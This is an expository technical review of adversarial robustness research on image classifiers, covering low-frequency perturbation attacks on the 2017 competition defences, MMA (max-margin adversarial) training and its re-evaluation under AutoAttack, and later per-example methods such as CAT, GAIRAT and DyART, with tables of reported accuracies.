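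Theory offers some reasons why the amount of data needed for robust learning should depend on the kind of data. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, lists the Borealis AI study beside a proof that a mixture of bell-curve distributions can require more examples for robust learning than a mixture of binary ones. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that the distance between classes also matters. When two classes are only just far enough apart for a robust linear boundary to exist, the number of examples needed to find it can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. With some extra separation, that number no longer depends on the dimension. Both results concern much simpler settings than a deep network trained on photographs.

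Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, resolved the conflict between the uniform-data result and the rounded digits. They proved that if a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 perturbations of size ε, then at least one class must place at least a 1 − δ share of its inputs in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions. A robust classifier therefore requires concentrated data. Rounded digits are an extreme case, since they all sit on corners of the cube, which have no volume. The impossibility results apply only when the data are spread out fairly evenly.

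Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could concentrate in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that few inputs of one class fall within 2ε of the regions where the others concentrate, and prove that a robust classifier exists when both conditions hold. The proof doesn't provide a general way to find one. It explains how rounded MNIST can be an exception to the uniform-data result, but it can't be used to predict that a particular network will score 43.2% on one version of CIFAR10 and 79.4% on another.

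More recent work on training data changes the pictures, so it tests the 2019 finding only indirectly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. For CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, more data brought little robustness without quality control. Careful selection mattered more than volume, which is at least consistent with Ding and colleagues' view that the number of training images is a poor guide to robustness.

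### Smooth perturbations and the 2017 defences

An attacker can also restrict the kind of perturbation. According to *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), searching only among smooth perturbations consistently produces near-optimal ones. Smoothness itself might help, or any restriction might help by giving the attacker fewer directions to search. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) designed an experiment to distinguish between these two explanations.

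They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a 299 × 299 image as a sum of 299 × 299 wave patterns, each with its own strength. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. A frequency mask transforms the perturbation, sets the strengths of the unwanted waves to zero and transforms the result back. The attack computes its gradient through the mask, so it searches for the best perturbation within the permitted frequencies instead of filtering an ordinary one afterwards.

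The low-frequency mask keeps the 128 lowest frequencies in each direction, or 128² of 299² components (18.3%). Three control masks keep the same number of components, taken from the high frequencies, the middle ones or a random selection. The low-frequency attack beat the other three in every setting. Since all four masks reduce the search space equally, this suggests that a smaller search space was not the reason for the earlier success. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave results similar to those of the low-frequency mask.

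The targets came from a 2017 competition on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 possible labels, held at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The four best defences each put a preprocessing step in front of a group of classifiers that included the same adversarially trained network. The winner used a network trained to remove perturbations, and the others used random resizing and padding, geometric distortions, or median smoothing. Sharma and colleagues placed each step in front of the adversarially trained network and compared the results with those of an undefended network, using 1,000 images and the competition's limit of ε = 16/255.

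The defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one, and the winning preprocessor gave the network behind it no protection against them. Median smoothing, for example, leaves gradual changes almost untouched. The unrestricted attack worked better than the low-frequency one against the undefended network, but the defences weakened only the unrestricted attack.

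The study found a weakness in defences that an attacker with full access to the model and enough steps could already defeat. The unrestricted attack consistently succeeded against the adversarially trained network when it had ten steps and direct access, so smoothness gave no advantage there. Smoothness helped when the attacker had only one step, wanted a particular wrong label, or had to get past a preprocessor. It also helped with transfer attacks on defended models, unless the attacker wanted a particular label.

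On CIFAR10, the blind spot did not appear. Sharma and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, and restricting the frequencies only made the attack worse:

| Frequencies kept in each direction | White-box success rate | Transfer from another adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

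Sharma and colleagues attribute this to image size, since a picture 32 pixels wide has few frequencies. But the two experiments also differ in how the target network was trained. The ImageNet network was trained on one-step perturbations, many of them computed on other networks, whereas the CIFAR10 network was trained against PGD. Better training could explain the missing blind spot just as well as smaller pictures could.

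### What visibility does to the claim

At 16/255, people could see that the low-frequency perturbations had altered the picture, but they could still tell what it showed. Ordinary perturbations of the same ℓ∞ size were not noticeable. The norm does not distinguish fine speckle from a broad smear of the same strength.

The result against the competition defences is still valid, because the smooth perturbations obeyed the competition's rule. But the study did not establish that those defences fail against smooth changes that are invisible, as many readers would expect "adversarial" changes to be. Sharma and colleagues drew the hopeful conclusion that, if smooth changes are visible, a model that relies on low frequencies might resist all invisible changes without the extra computation of adversarial training.

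That hope depends on the perturbation size. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that low-frequency perturbations were imperceptible on larger datasets, where they used ε = 4/255, a quarter of the competition's limit. A model that relied on low frequencies would still be open to imperceptible attacks.

### Later work on frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, supported the idea that adversarial training protects some frequencies at the expense of others. They added random waves of a single frequency to CIFAR10 images. The adversarially trained network handled high frequencies much better than a standard one, and the lowest frequencies somewhat worse. Real distortions followed the same pattern. Under the most severe loss of contrast, which is mostly a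 low-frequency change, accuracy was 85.66% with standard training and 55.29% with adversarial training. This is compatible with the CIFAR10 result of Sharma and colleagues, because random waves are not attacks, and the ℓ2 norm of these waves was more than twice that of a change of 8/255 to every value.

Maiya and colleagues posed the more serious challenge by restricting PGD to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR10, high-frequency attacks worked best against standard networks, and low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, this reversal did not occur, and adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that adversarial training on ImageNet neglects low frequencies. They are consistent with the view that the 2017 networks had trained against weak attacks, though the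 smaller ε may also have contributed.

Sharma and colleagues had left open whether networks are vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations because robustness to them is inherently difficult or because training rarely includes them. When Maiya and colleagues trained networks on such perturbations, the networks became robust to them on every dataset tested. So the difficulty isn't inherent, at least at those perturbation sizes.

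Maiya and colleagues concluded that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that they depend on which frequencies the model uses. It found CIFAR10 networks sensitive to both low and high frequencies, and TinyImageNet networks much more sensitive to low frequencies.

The type of network also matters. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) compares convolutional networks, which were common in 2019, with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them to each other. For convolutional networks, an attack's strength lay mainly in the middle and high frequencies, while vision transformers were more sensitive to the low and middle ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*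 (2026) again finds a difference between datasets. A standard ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR10 counterpart.

Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked such models with PGD at 8/255, using all frequencies, only low frequencies or only high frequencies. All three attacks were highly effective, and the low-frequency attack succeeded on 79% of 400 samples. Sharma and colleagues had also found undefended networks vulnerable to attacks well beyond the low frequencies. A defence that filters out a single band is therefore unlikely to be enough.

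## MMA training: a separate perturbation size for each training example

Standard adversarial training attacks every training image with the same perturbation size, ε, although images have different margins. A sharp picture of a truck may be far from the network's decision boundary, while a blurry picture of a cat may be very close to the boundary with dogs. An ε of 8/255 is then too small to challenge the network on the truck and possibly too large for it to withstand on the cat. MMA (max-margin adversarial) training estimates each image's margin as the network learns and uses it as the ε for that image. Ding and colleagues based the method on a result about how a training step changes a margin.

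### How a margin grows

Let φ(x, θ) be the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. This lead is positive where the network is right, negative where it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary. Let x̂ be the boundary point closest to the input x, so that the margin d is the distance between them. When training changes the parameters θ, the margin follows

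∇_θ d = ∇_θ φ(x̂, θ) / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂, θ)‖_q

where q is 2 for ℓ2 margins and 1 for ℓ∞ margins.

Suppose a training step raises φ at x̂ by a small amount. The network now classifies x̂ correctly, so the attacker has to move the input a little further. The extra distance depends on how fast φ falls with distance, which is the denominator. The closest boundary point may also move sideways, but because it was the closest, a small sideways move barely changes the distance. In the linear panda classifier, φ is the score and the denominator is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. Adding 0.1 to the constant lengthens the margin by 0.1/30.72, from 4.15/255 to 4.98/255.

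Xu, Sun and colleagues proved this version in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Ding and colleagues' earlier formula doesn't cover the ℓ∞ norm. As printed, it also lacks a minus sign, which it needs because they wrote it in terms of a loss, and the loss has to fall for the margin to rise. Their training method still goes in the right direction, because it finds x̂ and lowers the loss there.

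In practice, MMA training lowers the cross-entropy loss at x̂. With two classes, the gradient of this loss on the boundary is exactly −½ times the gradient of φ, so gradient descent on the loss moves the parameters in the same direction as gradient ascent on φ. With more classes, the match is only approximate, because cross-entropy also depends on the scores of the other wrong classes.

### What a fixed ε does to the margin

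Ding and colleagues showed that lowering the loss at the worst point within a fixed ε can affect the margin in three ways, depending on whether ε is equal to, below or above the margin. The linear classifier, with its margin of 4.15/255, illustrates all three.

If ε is exactly 4.15/255, the lowest score within ε of the example is zero, at x̂. Any update that raises the lowest score within ε above zero makes the classifier correct everywhere within ε, so the margin grows.

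At ε = 4/255, the worst score is 0.018. Suppose an update doubles every weight and adjusts the constant so that the clean image scores 0.983. The worst score rises to 0.019, so the loss falls, but the margin shrinks to 4.08/255. The margin can't shrink below 4/255 while the worst score stays positive. Training with an ε below the margin therefore raises a lower bound on the margin.

At ε = 8/255, the worst score is −0.464. If an update halves every weight and the clean image then scores 0.2, the worst score improves to −0.282, but the margin shrinks to 3.32/255. This time, training gives no lower bound on the margin. It has only moved a surface beyond the decision boundary farther from the image, and the distance to that surface is an upper bound on the margin.

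This makes a large ε risky, particularly early in training, when most margins are small. One remedy is to start with a small ε and raise it gradually. MMA training is instead designed to keep the ε for each image equal to that image's margin.

### The algorithm

For each batch, MMA training goes through these steps:

1. Classify the clean images and separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones. For the wrong ones, which have no margin to extend, the trainer uses the ordinary clean loss.
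2. Run PGD on each correctly classified image, using the perturbation length stored for that image on the previous pass as ε.
3. Search by bisection along the direction PGD has found. If PGD reached 8/255 on the panda, the search would try 4/255 (still right), 6/255 (wrong), 5/255 (wrong) and so on, closing in on 4.15/255. If PGD failed to fool the network, the search continues outwards in the same direction, up to a maximum length.
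4. Store the length at which the prediction changes. This is the new estimate of the margin.
5. If the length is below a threshold, d_max, train on the boundary point. Images with larger margins need no further push.
6. Add the clean loss on the whole batch, with a weight of one third.

The bisection takes little compute because it only runs the network forwards. However, it searches only along the direction PGD found. If the boundary is closer in another direction, the stored length is longer than the true margin, and the network trains on a boundary point that isn't the closest.

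The threshold d_max still has to be chosen by hand, but it affects training differently from ε. An image with a margin of 3/255 is trained with a perturbation size of about 3/255 whether d_max is 12/255 or 32/255. Ordinary adversarial training with ε set to 32/255 would attack that image at more than ten times its margin.

### Results on CIFAR10

Ding and colleagues tested their ℓ∞ networks with 320 PGD attacks per image, some computed on the target network and others transferred from other models. MMA-32 is the network trained with a d_max of 32/255, and PGD-8 is the one trained with a fixed ε of 8/255.

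At 8/255, MMA-32 and PGD-8 had almost the same robust accuracy, at 47.18% and 46.47%. Their clean accuracy was 84.36% and 85.14%. The gaps were larger at other perturbation sizes, with PGD-8 ahead at 4/255 (67.73% to 64.82%) and MMA-32 ahead at 16/255 (18.91% to 12.33%). Ding and colleagues based their case for MMA training on this balance across perturbation sizes, since a defender rarely knows how large an attack will be.

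The experiments also supported the warning about large ε. PGD-24's accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training succeeded when the team raised ε gradually to the same 24/255. In the ℓ2 experiments, the team measured the margins of a sample of training images. After MMA training, 20.4% of them had margins below 0.05, compared with 37.8% after PGD training.

TRADES, a method published by another group in 2019, did better than MMA in Ding and colleagues' tests. It adds to the clean loss a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. TRADES scored 52.92% at 8/255 and led at every perturbation size up to 12/255. Ding and colleagues also averaged the scores over clean images and eight perturbation sizes from 4/255 to 32/255. TRADES had the highest average, 30.46% against 29.39% for MMA-32, and also led when the clean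 images were left out, with 23.65% against 22.51%. The TRADES network was larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### AutoAttack finds a gap

AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, the same month Ding and colleagues posted the final version of their paper. Two of its four attacks are forms of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε, and when progress stalls, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far. One increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, also targets particular classes but looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks.

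The targeted PGD attack uses a loss based on ratios between class scores, because these ratios stay the same when every score is multiplied by the same number. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying every class score by 1,000 can therefore stop an attack that uses cross-entropy from working, even though it changes no prediction.

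*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* puts the MMA network at 41.44%, which is 5.74 points below the published figure. The drops were smaller for Mądry and colleagues' network (3.00 points) and TRADES (3.35 points), but 13 of the 49 deterministic models tested dropped by more than ten points.

A more revealing comparison sets AutoAttack beside the 320 attacks that Ding and colleagues had run on the same three networks:

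| Network | 320 PGD attacks | AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD | AutoAttack's targeted PGD | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-32 | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.68% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 52.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |

AutoAttack tested TRADES at 0.031, slightly below 8/255. On the other groups' networks, the 320 attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack, so the original evaluation was not careless, but it overstated the robustness of the one network it was meant to promote. The 320 attacks missed weaknesses that targeted PGD found almost on its own, which suggests that using different kinds of attacks matters more than repeating similar ones.

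It isn't clear why MMA training leaves this gap. The single search direction may be the cause, since PGD could miss nearby boundaries with other classes, but fixed-ε networks are also trained with PGD, and Mądry and colleagues' network has hardly any gap. Ordinary gradient masking seems an unlikely cause, because Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks on the MMA network, at 55.53%.

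Other MMA results held up well under AutoAttack. The ℓ2 network's accuracy fell only from 66.18% to 66.09% at ε = 0.5. On MNIST, the MMA network fell from 92.59% to 91.40%, still above the 88.50% of Mądry and colleagues' network. The margin formula is a mathematical result, so it doesn't depend on any test. The narrow lead over PGD-8 at 8/255 is less certain. AutoAttack's published results don't include PGD-8, but the lead was only 0.71 points, much smaller than the 5.74-point drop.

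Xu and colleagues later compared the methods on a single, wider network, using AutoAttack. MMA training scored 44.02% at 8/255, and fixed-ε training scored 53.20%. MMA also scored lower on clean images and at all four other attack sizes, including 16/255, where it scored 13.78% against 16.12%. These results undercut the claim of a better balance across attack sizes. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they tuned every method for its best score at 8/255, and their MMA network did better than the original.

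### Methods that followed

Customized adversarial training, introduced in *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020), also keeps a separate ε for each image but doesn't search for the boundary. Every ε starts at zero. Each time an image comes up in training, the method attacks it at slightly more than its current ε and keeps the increase only if the attack fails. The same attack supplies the training example, so adjusting ε takes almost no extra computation.

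Cheng and colleagues argue that changing ε alone does not work well, because the label should change too. An image pushed to the boundary between two classes should get a prediction of about 50% for each, but ordinary training teaches the model to predict 100% for the original class. They therefore soften each label in proportion to the image's ε. They report 73% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at 8/255 under PGD, with 93.48% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy should be tested with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it, because five CIFAR10 defences with published scores between 57% and 69% each lost between 23 and 40 points under that attack.

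*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, attacks every image at the same ε but weights the images differently in training. It counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify each image, and gives more weight to images that need fewer steps. The argument for explicit weights is that training on high-loss examples teaches the network to prevent them, so the loss alone no longer emphasizes vulnerable images enough.

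The step count is a crude measure of distance, and GAIRAT's robustness was fragile. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied the network's class scores by a constant before running PGD, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. The cross-entropy loss is sensitive to the scale of these scores, a weakness that AutoAttack's ratios avoid.

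Xu and colleagues applied one step of fixed-ε adversarial training to each of two partly trained networks and calculated which way the boundary moved relative to every image in the batch. It moved closer to about 29% of the images with margins below 8/255, even though the step had trained on them. All the images share one network, which can't always move its boundary away from one image without moving it towards another.

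Xu and colleagues' method, DyART, gives priority to the smallest margins. It minimizes exp(−αd)/α for each margin d below a cutoff, so a margin near zero counts for more than one near the cutoff. MMA training averages the loss over its boundary points without this priority. Xu and colleagues also object that MMA treats the denominator of the margin formula as a constant. This changes only the length of the step for a single image, but across a batch it gives some images too much influence and others too little, so the combined step no longer follows the gradient of the average margin.

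| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART beats MMA by more than ten points at 8/255, but the priority it gives to small margins probably explains little of this. With the published settings for CIFAR10, α = 3 and a cutoff of 16/255, an image on the decision boundary gets only about 21% more weight than one at the cutoff. The denominator and the more careful search for boundary points, which uses an adapted version of FAB, are more likely causes. Despite its added complexity, DyART is only 1.5 points ahead of plain fixed-ε training.

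Extra training data made a much larger difference. With additional images from a generative model, DyART reached 63.89% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.69% clean accuracy. The best results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, are higher still. RobustBench accepts results from AutoAttack and from attacks designed for a particular defence. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page, which copies a few RobustBench entries, lists a 2023 network first, with 71.1% on CIFAR10 at 8/255. The current record is at least that high, some 30 points above the original MMA network.

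Researchers still use the idea of treating training images differently. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) presents MMA and customized adversarial training as ways to avoid a uniform ε. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that saves computation by running PGD only on selected images, favouring those on which φ, the network's lead for the right class, is close to zero.

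*MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on machine learning research tasks, includes another such adversarial training method, written by GPT-5.4. The weight it gives each image also depends on φ, and rises from about 0.35 for images the network classifies correctly with high confidence to 1 for those it gets badly wrong. Using φ avoids the search for a boundary point, but Xu and colleagues point out that a larger lead in class scores need not mean a larger margin. For example, multiplying all the panda classifier's weights and its constant by ten raises the lead from 0.5 to 5 but leaves the margin at 4.15/255.
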